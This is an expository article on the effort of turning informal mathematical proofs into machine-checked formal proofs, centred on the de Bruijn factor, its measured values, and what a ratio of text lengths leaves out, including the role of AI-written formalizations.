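# The Cost of Formalizing Mathematics and the de Bruijn Factor

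## What does it take to turn an ordinary proof into one a computer can check?

A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. The proofs in journals and textbooks are informal. They mix ordinary sentences with symbols, and other mathematicians judge whether they are right. Formalization is the work of turning informal mathematics into formal text, and the word also refers to the resulting text. People do this work in a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs, such as Lean, Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Mizar.

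Farmer (2026) estimates in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* that no more than 1% of people who use mathematics work with proof assistants. This is a rough estimate, based on fewer than 300,000 users of proof assistants and more than 30 million mathematicians, scientists, engineers and computing professionals. A formal proof gives very strong assurance that a theorem holds, but for decades writing one took far more work than writing the informal proof. Where formal proofs are practical depends on how much extra work they take and how much of it AI systems can now do.

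### A small example

If a natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on) is less than 2, then n + 3 is less than 5. To prove this in prose, we can add 3 to each side of n < 2. The inequality still holds, so n + 3 < 2 + 3, which is 5.

The example comes from Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*. With the names changed, their Lean version looks like this:

```lean
theorem add_three_lt (n : Nat) (h : n < 2) : n + 3 < 5 := by
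  exact Nat.add_lt_add_right h 3
```

The word `theorem` marks the start of a statement with a proof, and `add_three_lt` is the name later proofs can use to cite it. The brackets hold the assumptions. `(n : Nat)` introduces a variable n whose type, or kind of object, is natural number. `(h : n < 2)` is the hypothesis, labeled h so that the proof can refer to it. The conclusion, `n + 3 < 5`, comes after the next colon.

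The sign `:=` separates the statement from the proof, and `by` opens a list of tactics, which are commands that build a proof or search for one. This proof needs only one tactic, `exact`, which supplies the whole argument by applying the lemma `Nat.add_lt_add_right` to the hypothesis h and the number 3. The lemma, which is already in Lean's library, says that a strict inequality still holds when the same number is added on the right of both sides. It gives n + 3 < 2 + 3, and Lean computes that 2 + 3 is 5. The informal proof uses the same rule without having to name it.

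### Defining, stating and proving

Every formalization requires defining the objects, stating the theorem and proving it. In the example above, Lean's developers had already defined natural numbers, addition and the sign <, so only the statement and the proof were left to write.

A 2024 beginners' guide from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB) illustrates the separation with the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even. Stating this in Lean requires a definition of "even". Mathlib, the main community library of formalized mathematics for Lean, has one: an integer is even if it equals r + r for some integer r. The statement then lists two integers, a hypothesis that each is even, and the conclusion that their sum is even. In place of the proof, the guide has `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean process the statement while the proof is missing. The proof, which can be added later, is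 that if the two integers are r + r and s + s, their sum is (r + s) + (r + s), which has the required form.

Definitions can be a large part of the work of formalizing research mathematics. Rammal and colleagues point out that a theorem about compact metric spaces first requires formal definitions of metrics, topological spaces and compactness, along with the lemmas that connect them. Mathlib supplies many such foundations in its roughly 2.1 million lines. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* gives its size in 2026 as roughly 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions. It covers algebra and category theory well but has large gaps in differential geometry and partial differential equations. In May 2026, Rammal and colleagues judged that the preparatory work in Lean would still take prohibitively long for most current research.

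### What the kernel checks

Tactics are conveniences, and nobody has to trust them. Whatever commands a user types, Lean produces a proof term, an expression in its underlying logic that spells out how the conclusion follows. A small part of the proof assistant, the kernel, then checks this term against a fixed set of rules. If a bug in a tactic produces a faulty term, the kernel rejects it, so users can safely add their own tactics. The same protection applies when an AI system writes the proof.

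This arrangement means that readers have to trust the checking program instead of the proof. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, describes the standard answer, the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. It requires the checker to be small enough for a person to verify its code by hand. Such a checker is possible because the logical systems underneath mathematics are so small that a logician can write one down from memory in a couple of pages.

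When the kernel accepts a proof, it has established that this exact statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore skip the proof and read only the statement and the definitions it uses. The Lean reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only validity. Whether a formal statement or definition means what the informal one meant is called faithfulness, and people can get it wrong even when the proof is perfect.

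The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program get any statement, even a false one, past the kernel. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, since fixed. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. Several other kernels exist, and Lean (2026) runs a public site where anyone can submit another, because a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug in one of them. The attack required deliberate trickery, so it casts little doubt on proofs that people wrote in good faith, but it matters more for proofs from a source with a reason to cheat.

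### Why the formal text is longer

Informal proofs are short partly because readers fill in some of the steps. A careful proof on paper that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² is a chain of six equalities, and most authors would leave it out. Watkins (2025), in *Maths in a Minute*, does the same calculation in Lean, rewriting the left-hand side one rule at a time. Each rule is a separate library lemma: x² is x times x, multiplication distributes over addition, ab equals ba, and x + x equals 2x. The Lean proof must also cite the associative law, a step with no counterpart on paper. Lean parses a² + ab + ab + b² as ((a² + ab) + ab) + b², so the brackets have to be moved before the two middle terms can be combined.

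Tactics remove much of this length. According to Imperial College London's guide *ring*, the `ring` tactic proves identities of this kind for real numbers, integers and many other systems. It ignores hypotheses, which a human reader would find odd. Given x = y², it can't prove x² = y⁴ until the user substitutes y² for x. A good tactic shortens what a person types, but the proof term it builds for the kernel may still be long.

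Some gaps are harder to close with a command. Tao (2024) observes in *Machine assisted proof* that the "obvious" parts of an argument can take longer to formalize than the important parts. For example, given three sets A, B and C, an element of (A × B) × C has the form ((a, b), c), whereas an element of A × (B × C) has the form (a, (b, c)). Mathematicians treat the two products as the same object, but in most formal systems they are different. Whoever formalizes the proof therefore has to define a translation between them and show that whatever holds for one carries over to the other. Even an expression such as aᵇ may need extra information, because the kind of exponentiation depends on whether a and b are natural, real or complex numbers, and the choice can matter for 0⁰.

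A mathematician writing an informal proof can also cite a theorem from a 1960 paper in one line, and readers will accept the citation. A proof assistant can use the theorem only if it is already in the library or the user's own files. Otherwise, someone has to formalize it, along with any missing results that its proof depends on. Two informal pages of equal length and difficulty can therefore take very different amounts of work to formalize, depending on what earlier contributors added to the library.

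### Placeholders and blueprints

Teams rarely write large formalizations in order from the first line to the last. They can use `sorry` in place of missing proofs, write down all the main statements, check that the final theorem follows from them, and then fill the gaps in any order. The risk is that a theorem can look finished when it isn't, because in an editor Lean marks it as proved even if something it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, including any `sorry`, which appears as `sorryAx`.

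Teams organize this work with a blueprint, a detailed informal plan that splits a proof into small linked statements that can be formalized separately. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a tool by Patrick Massot that draws the plan as a graph, with a node for each definition or theorem and an arrow from it to every result that uses it. The paper's toy example is the theorem that a + b = b + a for natural numbers. It uses the definition of the natural numbers and two lemmas, 0 + b = b and (a + 1) + b = (a + b) + 1. The proof is by induction on a, which means proving the case a = 0 and then showing that if the theorem holds for a, it also holds for a + 1. The first lemma proves the case a = 0. In the Lean file, that case is already proved, but the step from a to a + 1 has only a placeholder that names the lemma it will need.

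In the graph for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in combinatorics that Tao and others proved in 2023 and then formalized, rectangles stand for definitions and ellipses for theorems. Watkins (2025), in *Proofs assistants (part 2)*, describes how the nodes turned green one after another as contributors finished them. The contributors did not all have to understand the whole proof. Some were computer scientists, and some just enjoyed puzzles. Each piece had an exact statement, and the proof assistant could check it without reference to the others.

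A blueprint also shows where a formalization has gone wrong. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 Pro draft a blueprint for Taylor's theorem in several variables, then had another AI system, Aristotle, try to fill in the placeholders. After a round of revision, three nodes still had no proof. Some of the lemmas were false because the draft used the ordinary derivative for a function that is differentiable only on a closed interval, where the derivative at the endpoints must be taken within the interval. The team corrected the statements and proved the remaining lemmas by hand.

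### Automath and the four kinds of cost

De Bruijn was already known for his work in number theory and combinatorics when he designed the first version of a formal language for mathematics in 1967, at Eindhoven in the Netherlands. According to Dechesne and Nederpelt (2012), in *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his road to Automath*, he wanted the language of the project that followed, Automath, to express any piece of mathematics, stay close to the way mathematicians write, and let a computer check the result. While most other researchers in the field were trying to make computers find proofs, de Bruijn took on the more modest task of checking proofs that people already had. He hoped that mathematicians would have a proof checker on their desks within one or two decades.

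The project showed that this was technically possible in October 1975, when a computer at Eindhoven verified a formal translation of an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*. The translation filled about 500 pages, and the program that checked it took up only a few pages. But mathematicians did not adopt the method. Barendregt, who admired Automath, called the level of detail it demanded somewhat painful. De Bruijn wrote of a "loss factor" between informal text and its longer formal translation. For the systems of 2007, Barendregt estimated that each page of informal mathematics would take about five working days to formalize and produce four formal pages.

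Pages and working days measure different things, and neither covers the whole cost of a formal proof. Four costs need separate accounts:

- **Length** is the amount of formal text, which someone has to store, maintain and sometimes read.
- **Human time** is the work of people who write the definitions, statements and proofs, or who direct an AI system that writes them.
- **Money** includes wages and computing, and now also the price of running AI models.
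- **Checking effort** is what remains for the reader after the kernel has accepted the proof, chiefly the work of comparing the formal statement and its definitions with the informal ones.

An AI system may save months of human time but produce a longer text and a large computing bill. A longer proof doesn't necessarily give the reader more to check, because the kernel checks the proof. But a theorem that rests on hundreds of new definitions can take a specialist days to read, even if its proof is short.

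## What is the de Bruijn factor, and what values has it taken?

The de Bruijn factor is the size of a formal text divided by the size of the informal text it translates. If ten pages of a textbook become forty formal pages, the factor is 4.

The idea comes from de Bruijn's loss factor, which he discussed in a 1980 survey of Automath, in a passage quoted in Wiedijk's *The De Bruijn Factor* (2000). After several experiments in translating mathematics, de Bruijn concluded that the factor was constant, stressing that "it does not increase if we go further in the book". He put it at "something like 10 or 20" and thought that efficient abbreviations could reduce it. He was describing very meticulous informal texts, which already spell out most of their steps.

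### Why constancy matters more than size

With a constant factor of 20, a 300-page book becomes 6,000 formal pages. That is a lot of work, but it is predictable, since a book twice as long takes twice as much. More people or better tools can make it feasible.

If the factor started at 10 and doubled with every chapter, it would reach 5,120 by chapter ten, and a 20-page chapter would need more than 100,000 formal pages. Advanced mathematics rests on many layers of earlier definitions and theorems, so this growth would make most of it impractical to formalize. A better proof assistant that halved the factor would let formalizers get only one chapter further.

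Growth of this kind is a real danger because definitions build on one another. If each new concept mentions the previous one twice, the twentieth concept, written out in full, contains the most basic one 2²⁰ times, which is more than a million. A formal language avoids this by letting the author name each definition and use the name from then on. Similarly, a proof in the last chapter can cite a theorem from the first in one line. Informal books save space in the same way, so the formal and informal texts plausibly grow at the same rate.

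### Wiedijk's definition

De Bruijn's remark left open how to measure the length of a text. Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Nijmegen, named the ratio after de Bruijn and made it precise:

de Bruijn factor = size of the formal text ÷ size of the informal text

He measures the informal text by the size of its file in TeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use to write papers. He compresses both files with the standard program gzip before dividing their sizes.

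He compresses them because raw file sizes depend on habits that have nothing to do with mathematics. The TeX command for ⇔ is `\Leftrightarrow`, which takes 15 characters, while a proof assistant may write `<=>`, which takes 3. One author may indent with a tab where another uses eight spaces, although the two files look identical on the screen. Gzip replaces a repeated string with a short reference to an earlier copy, so long names and runs of spaces add little to the compressed size, and deleting spaces from the formal file can't improve the ratio much.

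Wiedijk calls the ratio of the raw file sizes the apparent de Bruijn factor, and the ratio of the compressed file sizes the intrinsic one. His main example is the Automath translation of Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, which builds the number systems from the natural numbers to the complex numbers. The formal file is 736 kilobytes and the TeX file is 189, so the apparent factor is 736/189 = 3.9. After compression the sizes are 155 and 42 kilobytes, so the intrinsic factor is 155/42 = 3.7. Both are well below the 10 or 20 that de Bruijn had suggested for Automath.

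One fragment shows where the extra text comes from. To prove that every nonempty set N of natural numbers has a smallest element, Landau takes M to be the set of numbers less than or equal to every element of N. He shows in one sentence that M does not contain every number, because for each y in N, y + 1 > y and so y + 1 is not in M.

The Automath version first assumes that M contains every number, then reaches a contradiction in six labeled steps. It cites the theorem that y + 1 > y and deduces that y + 1 is not less than or equal to y. So y + 1 fails the test for membership in M, which contradicts the assumption. The sixth step uses the fact that N has at least one element, which guarantees that there is such a y. Landau leaves that step to the reader.

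Wiedijk's paper gives raw and compressed sizes for two more texts, both in Mizar:

| Text and system | Informal, raw | Formal, raw | Apparent factor | Informal, compressed | Formal, compressed | Intrinsic factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landau's book, Automath | 189K | 736K | 3.9 | 42K | 155K | 3.7 |
| Paper on finite topology, Mizar | 7.7K | 35.3K | 4.6 | 2.6K | 8.0K | 3.1 |
| Handbook on continuous lattices, Mizar | 11.7K | 78.4K | 6.7 | 4.0K | 16.3K | 4.1 |

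He concludes that formal and informal files compress about equally well, so the apparent and intrinsic factors are roughly the same. That is true of Landau's book, but for the Mizar texts the apparent factor is about one and a half times the intrinsic one. One likely reason is that a compression program finds more repetition in a long file than in a short one, and when the informal text is only a few pages, only the formal file is long. For a short text, the raw and compressed ratios are therefore not directly comparable.

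### Nine texts, ten ratios

Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"*, which he last changed in 2012, lists intrinsic factors for nine texts. One text has two values because it was formalized in two systems. HOL is a family of proof assistants that includes HOL Light, and Isar is the language in which Isabelle users write readable proofs.

| Informal text | Subject | System | Intrinsic factor |
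|---|---|---|---|
| Landau, *Grundlagen der Analysis* (whole book) | Arithmetic | Automath | 3.7 |
| Nakamura, Fuwa and Imura, paper on finite topology and image processing (one section) | Computer science | Mizar | 3.1 |
| Gierz and others, *A Compendium of Continuous Lattices* (four pages) | Logic | Mizar | 4.1 |
| Knopp, *Theory and Application of Infinite Series* (three pages) | Analysis | HOL | 3.7 |
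| Engelking, *General Topology* (one page) | Topology | HOL | 3.7 |
| Cohen, *Computability and Logic* (four pages) | Algebra | HOL | 4.1 |
| Proof that the multiset order is well-founded (one page) | Logic | HOL | 1.3 |
| The same page | Logic | Isar | 1.1 |
| Whyburn, *Topological Analysis* (one page) | Topological analysis | HOL | 8.8 |
| Nathanson, *Additive Number Theory* (one page) | Number theory | HOL | 0.44 |

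Six of the ten values lie between 3.1 and 4.1, which agrees with Barendregt's estimate of four formal pages for each informal one. The other four each come from a single page. In a text that short, one awkward step or one powerful tactic can change the ratio a lot, but over a whole book these effects tend to average out.

The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of 20, and both come from HOL. The one text that people formalized in two systems, HOL and Isabelle, has nearly the same value in each. In this small sample, the choice of text mattered much more than the choice of system. But one pair of formalizations is weak evidence, especially since the two systems are closely related.

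The formal version of the page from Nathanson's book is less than half as long as the original, although Wiedijk wrote in 2000 that a formal text could probably never be as short as the informal one. A formal text can be shorter when a tactic replaces a calculation that the informal author writes out, or when the informal text includes explanation that the formal one omits.

### Why so many values are near four

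Wiedijk attributes the factor to how much detail the informal text contains and how much the proof assistant lets its user leave out. These two effects can offset each other. Mizar works at a higher level than Automath, so a Mizar text should be shorter, yet the factor for the finite topology paper, 3.1, is only a little lower than Landau's 3.7. According to Wiedijk, this is because the paper is much less detailed than Landau's book. Near the end, the paper states several facts without proof and remarks that they are easy to derive, but anyone formalizing it has to derive them.

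Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), however, argue in *Thinking Machines* that the gap between informal and formal mathematics is larger than people often realize and hardly depends on how rigorous the prose looks, because even careful authors omit a great deal of logical detail. The first three rows of the table don't show which view is right. The factors for a meticulous book and two looser texts are close, as Asperti and colleagues would expect, but the looser texts were formalized in a more powerful system, which may have lowered their factors.

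Wiedijk suggests a different kind of reason for the cluster near 4. People seem to choose texts whose difficulty suits their system. On this account, someone who starts on a text with a factor of 30 is likely to give up and choose another, while someone whose system makes a text too easy looks for something more ambitious. The cluster would then reflect how much tedium people will put up with.

If Wiedijk is right, a typical factor of 4 is a poor forecast for a text that nobody chose with a proof assistant in mind, such as a paper that a journal wants to check. The average could also hide progress, because people may take on harder texts as proof assistants improve. It may then stay near 4 even though the factor for any given text has fallen.

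The explanation is an informal guess based on ten numbers. To test it, someone would have to choose the texts in advance or at random, and then formalize all of them, including those that turn out badly. Wiedijk imagined something similar in his paper, a benchmark of texts in various styles for comparing proof assistants, but he thought the technology of the time was not ready for it.

### Three later measurements

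In April 2020 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for a figure for Lean on the Lean community's chat server. In *de Bruijn factor of Lean?*, Buzzard (2020) doubted that a single number would make sense. A Mathlib-style formalization includes many supporting lemmas that no textbook mentions, it may draw on several books at once, and the ratio may differ between branches of mathematics. Mario Carneiro, another Lean user, replied that supporting lemmas should generally not count unless the informal text also contains them. He added that formal and informal texts that match closely enough to compare are rare.

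Bryan Gin-ge Chen then measured one such pair, the proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a statement about functions whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. After compression, the Lean file had 5,931 bytes and the TeX file 1,159, a factor of 5.12. When Chen removed the comments, which are notes for human readers that Lean ignores, the compressed Lean file shrank by a third to 3,960 bytes and the factor fell to 3.42. Wiedijk's definition does not specify whether to count comments, so either figure is defensible.

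A much larger project gave a higher value. Bayer, David and colleagues (2025), in *Diophantine Equations over Z*, studied polynomial equations with integer coefficients and integer solutions. They proved that equations with only 11 unknowns, though of enormous degree, can describe every set of natural numbers that such equations can describe at all. The argument runs through more than 30 intermediate polynomials, and the team checked it in Isabelle. Their formalization has 20,000 lines. They compare it with the 37 pages of the core argument, at about 45 lines per page:

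20,000 ÷ (37 × 45) = 20,000 ÷ 1,665 ≈ 12

This is a ratio of lines, not of compressed bytes. A line of Isabelle is often much shorter than a full line of print, which raises the ratio. The 20,000 lines also include proofs of every result from the literature that the team's proof depends on, while the 37 pages do not include all of them. The team also had to write more than 3,000 lines to extend Isabelle's library on polynomials in several variables. If those lines are part of the 20,000, the ratio without them is about 10.

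Wiedijk held that the factor has an objective value only when someone translates a text that already exists. Bayer and colleagues, however, wrote their paper and the formal proof side by side, and work on each led to changes in the other. They modeled at least one informal proof on a formal version they had already finished. A more detailed paper makes the denominator larger, so the ratio might have been higher if they had started from an ordinary article.

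At the other extreme, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, report a factor below 1 for a piece of recent research. A family of sets is union-closed if the union of any two of its sets is also in the family. An example is the family containing the empty set, {a}, {a, b}, {b, c, d, e} and {a, b, c, d, e}. The conjecture, from 1979, is that in every finite union-closed family containing more than just the empty set, some element belongs to at least half of the sets. In the example, a belongs to three of the five sets.

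Aaronson, Ellis and Leader proved a special case in 2021, for families built by shifting a fixed set within a finite group. Their proof takes one page. The Isabelle version takes about 270 lines, including 100 for the main theorem. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson extracted the paper as plain text, compressed both files and found that the formal one was slightly smaller. They call this remarkable because, in their experience, a factor of 4 is more typical and 10 is not unusual.

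They give two reasons. The first is that the proof relies on the theory of sumsets, the sets formed by adding every element of one set to every element of another, which they had already formalized for an earlier project. The new file imports that theory, so the theory's length is not counted. The second is that Isabelle has good automation, especially Sledgehammer, a tool that searches the library for facts that prove the current goal. One of the three key facts in the argument took a single command to prove.

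The paper includes a literature review and a bibliography, which the formal file doesn't need, so a comparison with only the page that contains the proof would give a higher factor. On the other hand, about 53 of the formal lines prove that the main theorem implies this case of the conjecture, a step the paper leaves to the reader, and excluding them would lower the factor. The low value also fits Wiedijk's idea about selection, because the two formalizers chose a short proof in a field where they had already built the library.

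### A report of factors near 1,000

In his September 2026 blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow guessed that the de Bruijn factor is very large in theoretical computer science, especially in computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. He thought this might explain why so few theorems from the field existed in Lean. A reader commented that three recent formalizations about Turing machines had factors of around 1,000. All three are in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle formalizations. The reader did not explain how they got this number, but the Archive can be used to check it roughly.

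A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on one or more tapes. *Multitape Alphabet Enlargement and the Linear Speedup Theorem* (Salamon and Wehar, 2026) formalizes a classical result that any such machine with several tapes can be sped up by a constant factor. The faster machine packs a fixed number of neighboring cells into one block and simulates that many steps of the original machine at a time. The formalization follows a textbook by Hopcroft and Ullman, where the theorems are on pages 290 and 291. The formal document fills about 220 pages, even without the proofs.

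The Archive's page for *Multitape Alphabet Enlargement* lists 31 files. One of them, *Theory Wrap_Speedup*, has about 48,000 characters. If that length is typical, the whole formalization has about 1.5 million. Two textbook pages might hold 6,000 characters, which gives a ratio of about 250. A ratio of 1,000 would require an informal text of only about half a page.

These are raw sizes. Compression would probably lower the ratio, because the same long expression for the new machine recurs in one statement after another, and gzip stores repetitions compactly. Counting the definition of Turing machines, which Salamon and Wehar put in a separate entry, *Multitape Turing Machine Substrate* (2026), would raise it again. A factor in the hundreds is therefore credible for this theorem, but whether it reaches 1,000 depends on what one counts.

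Most of that length is bookkeeping. The textbook machine simulates each block of steps in eight moves, and in the formal version each move has its own definition, which fixes what the machine reads, what it stores and where every head goes. Salamon and Wehar must also specify how the machine first scans its input and rejects it if it is badly formed. They then have to prove that the new machine accepts an input exactly when the original does. Some of the length comes from going beyond the book, since they prove two corollaries that Hopcroft and Ullman only state and work out constants that the book leaves unspecified.

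For the other two formalizations, the ratio means much less. Salamon and Wehar's *Multitape Alphabet Reduction* (2026) shows that four tape symbols are enough for any machine with several tapes, with a constant slowdown. It runs to more than 150 pages without proofs. Textbooks treat the fact as folklore. One states it without analyzing the running time, and Hopcroft and Ullman leave the construction as an exercise. Dividing 150 pages by a sentence or two gives an enormous ratio, mainly because the textbook treatments are so short. Salamon and Wehar's *Multitape Alphabet Roundtrip* (2026) combines the two constructions and derives running times that, by their account, no earlier result provides, so there is no informal original from which to calculate a ratio.

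AI authorship may also contribute to the length. Salamon and Wehar used Anthropic's Claude models for the proof engineering, and another reader of Fortnow's blog said that, in their experience, AI authorship affects the size of such code much more than the subject does. Comparing the three formalizations can't separate the two explanations, because all three have the same subject and kind of authorship.

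### Is the factor constant?

The de Bruijn factor varies across texts. Measured values run from 0.44 to about 12, and the factor for the linear speedup theorem is probably far higher. No single number therefore describes the cost of formalizing mathematics, even when only length is counted.

De Bruijn, however, claimed only that the factor stays the same as one goes further into a single book, with the same author and the same formal language. A ratio for a whole text can't test this, because it is an average. Landau's apparent factor of 3.9 could come from a factor of 3.9 in every chapter, or from one that climbed steadily from 1 on the first page to 6.8 on the last. A proper test would compute the factor for each chapter, and Wiedijk has put both the TeX and the Automath files for Landau's book online.

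The measurements indirectly support the most important part of the claim, that depth alone does not make the factor grow. The handbook on continuous lattices is far more advanced than Landau's arithmetic, yet its factor is 4.1, compared with 3.7 for Landau's. The union-closed proof is research from 2021, and its factor is among the lowest. Its formalizers could cite the earlier theory, just as the paper did. The high values come from projects that had to build missing foundations as they went, or from informal texts that left nearly all the detail to the reader.

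The typical factor of 4 is therefore a weak guide for planning a formalization. If de Bruijn was right, it is better to formalize an early chapter of the book, measure its factor, and use that value for the rest. The estimate should hold as long as the author keeps to the same level of detail and the later chapters don't rely on outside results that the library lacks.

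## What does a ratio of lengths fail to measure?

Two teams can do the same amount of work and report very different de Bruijn factors. The ratio depends on how hard the mathematics was to formalize, but also on the style of the informal text, what the library already contained and which files the team counted.

### How much the informal author left out

Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis* takes 173 pages to build the arithmetic of the complex numbers from logic. Džamonja, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson think the same material could fit in a tenth of the space (*Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL*, 2020). If Landau's book had been that short, the same Automath translation would have had a factor of about 37 instead of 3.7.

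In their own project, they formalized a theorem of Jean Larson in infinite combinatorics from a terse proof of seven pages, or about 210 lines. The Isabelle version takes about 4,600 lines, a factor of 22. The ratio also varies a lot within the proof. For one lemma, 11 informal lines became 150 formal ones, a factor of 14. In another, the last nine lines became about 600, a factor of 67.

*Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) gives factors of about 25, 21 and 13 for results from three research papers, and attributes these high values to steps that the papers left out. Whoever formalizes the proofs has to fill in those steps, so a high factor can reflect real work. But one can't tell from the factor alone whether the theorem was hard to formalize or the original proof was brief.

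### What the library already contains

*The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) starts from a textbook proof, about ten lines long, that √2 is irrational. A Lean version that follows it step by step, written with the help of an AI model, takes 140 lines, a factor of 14. But Mathlib already contains the theorem, so a two-line file that cites it proves the same statement, and the factor drops to 0.2.

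When research is formalized, the library often contains only part of the background. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions important in number theory. The argument uses a classical theorem about the denominators of these fractions, and the paper refers readers to a textbook exercise for the theorem's proof. The Lean version includes a full proof of the theorem, which takes up more than 1,000 of its roughly 3,500 lines. If Mathlib had contained the theorem, the formal text would have been about 30% shorter.

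These 1,000 lines shouldn't count under the rule for supporting lemmas that Carneiro gave Buzzard, because the paper only cites the proof. Leaving them out makes the comparison between the two texts fairer but omits work that the formalization required.

It can also be hard to decide where the background ends. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) compares 12,400 formal lines with about 1,050 informal ones, a factor of 12. For the core proof of the first theorem alone, it compares 671 lines with 80, a factor of 8.4. But 150 of the 671 lines only prove that certain functions have a single value for each input. Without them, the factor would be 6.5.

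Carneiro also suggested making benchmarks from self-contained theorems. These would avoid the problem of background, but they would provide little information about research that builds on many earlier results.

### An example with four possible scores

Suppose a formal proof takes 600 lines and the background missing from the library takes another 1,800. One textbook explains the proof in 200 lines, and a research paper covers it in 40. The same formalization then has four possible factors:

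| What the team counts | Detailed source (200 lines) | Terse source (40 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof only (600 lines) | 3 | 15 |
| Proof and new background (2,400 lines) | 12 | 60 |

The formal text is the same in all four cases, but the theorem looks easy to formalize at a factor of 3 and almost impractical at 60. A published factor is therefore hard to interpret unless the team says which informal source it used and whether it counted the background.

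### Spreading the cost over later theorems

Counting all 1,800 lines of background against the first theorem overstates its cost if later theorems use them too. If n theorems share the background equally, each one accounts for 1,800/n lines. With the detailed source, the factor for the first theorem becomes

(600 + 1,800/n) ÷ 200 = 3 + 9/n

This is 12 if no other theorem uses the background, 6 if three theorems share it and 4 if nine do.

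The sumset theory behind the union-closed proof is an example of such sharing. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson developed it to formalize the Plünnecke–Ruzsa inequality, and Isabelle users have since built on it to formalize several more theorems, including Khovanskii's and Kneser's.

Nobody knows n in advance, and some background is never reused. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) measured how much of a library's text is in definitions, theorems and other declarations that only one other declaration in the library uses. The share was 31% in Mathlib and 61% in Atlas, an AI-written library of about 1.8 million lines. In Atlas, 37% of declarations are also private, meaning that no other file can use them, compared with 1% in Mathlib. These counts miss uses by other libraries, and Atlas is much younger than Mathlib, so its contributors may still reorganize it. For now, though, a large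 part of Atlas's background supports only one result, so the work of formalizing it isn't spread over several.

Background can also move into the library after a project ends. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) formalized a theorem about matrix-product states, which describe the quantum state of a chain of particles. The project's AI agents had to build the theory of completely positive maps, a tool from quantum theory. Mathlib later added these maps, and the team rebuilt its own library on the new version. A factor that counts only the project's own files would therefore depend on when someone measured it.

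One solution is to report both the lines a project wrote and the library lines they depend on. *FormaTheoria* (2026) does this for each section of two books on finite groups, with Mathlib as the library. One eight-page section has 4,009 project lines, or about 500 per page, and 19,528 lines from Mathlib, which bring the total to about 2,900 per page. Two other sections, each one page long, have combined counts of 5,034 and 103,572. The project count is closer to the new work, but only the combined count includes the earlier work that the result relies on.

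### Proofs that include computation

Some proofs rely on computation, which a ratio of lengths does not measure. In a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2016) argued that a "semiformal" (ordinary mathematical) proof of a major theorem should no longer be thought of as just a few hundred pages. He said it typically also includes a few hundred hours of computation, often with commercial software. He thought the important question was how much more computation the formal version needs.

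The de Bruijn factor does not measure computing time. Suppose a 100-page proof relies on 300 hours of computation. Its formal version fills 400 pages, and the computation takes 30,000 hours when a proof assistant verifies every step. The de Bruijn factor is 4, but the computing time has grown by a factor of 100.

A citation takes one line whether or not the cited result is checked again, so the length ratio also doesn't reflect that difference. The Flyspeck project formally verified the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, and its proof includes a very large computation. Chow asked whether anyone who cites the conjecture in a new formal proof must rerun that computation. He thought they probably shouldn't have to. But then mathematicians would depend on a database of results that someone had supposedly verified once and nobody ever checked again.

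### What compression corrects and what it leaves in

Compressing the files, as Wiedijk does, can change the ratio a lot. *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) reports an apparent factor of 5.4 before compression and an intrinsic factor of 3.3 after. Gzip shrank the informal text to 35% of its original size and the formal text to 22%, which suggests that the formal text was more repetitive.

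Compression works less well for comparing systems that store different things. Isabelle and HOL files contain commands that tell the software how to find a proof, but files for the proof assistant Metamath contain every inference, in a format that is already largely compressed, so gzip can't shrink them much further. *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016) estimates factors of 7.67 and 19.9 for these two theorems in Metamath. These values partly reflect steps that Metamath records but the other systems work out each time they check a file.

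Gzip looks for repeated strings, so it can miss an argument that appears twice with different names. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, calculated how much shorter proofs could be if each repeated piece were proved once and then reused. Mathlib's proofs already achieved 73% of the possible saving, compared with 31% for a sample of AI-written proofs from OpenAI. Gzip would remove only part of the remaining repetition.

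Names affect a text's length even after compression. Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib and found that it predicted OpenAI's text less well than Mathlib's. About 76% of the difference came from the names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions. Gzip works differently from this model, but it also uses more space for unfamiliar names, even if the mathematics is the same.

### Time and money

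Time per page measures human work more directly. The Mizar project took 284 days to formalize 80 pages, or about half a week per page. Džamonja and colleagues spent about four months on Larson's seven pages, or about 2.5 weeks per page, not counting two months on prerequisites. Of these two projects, the one with the higher length ratio also took more time per page, but the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein found that line counts predict time badly.

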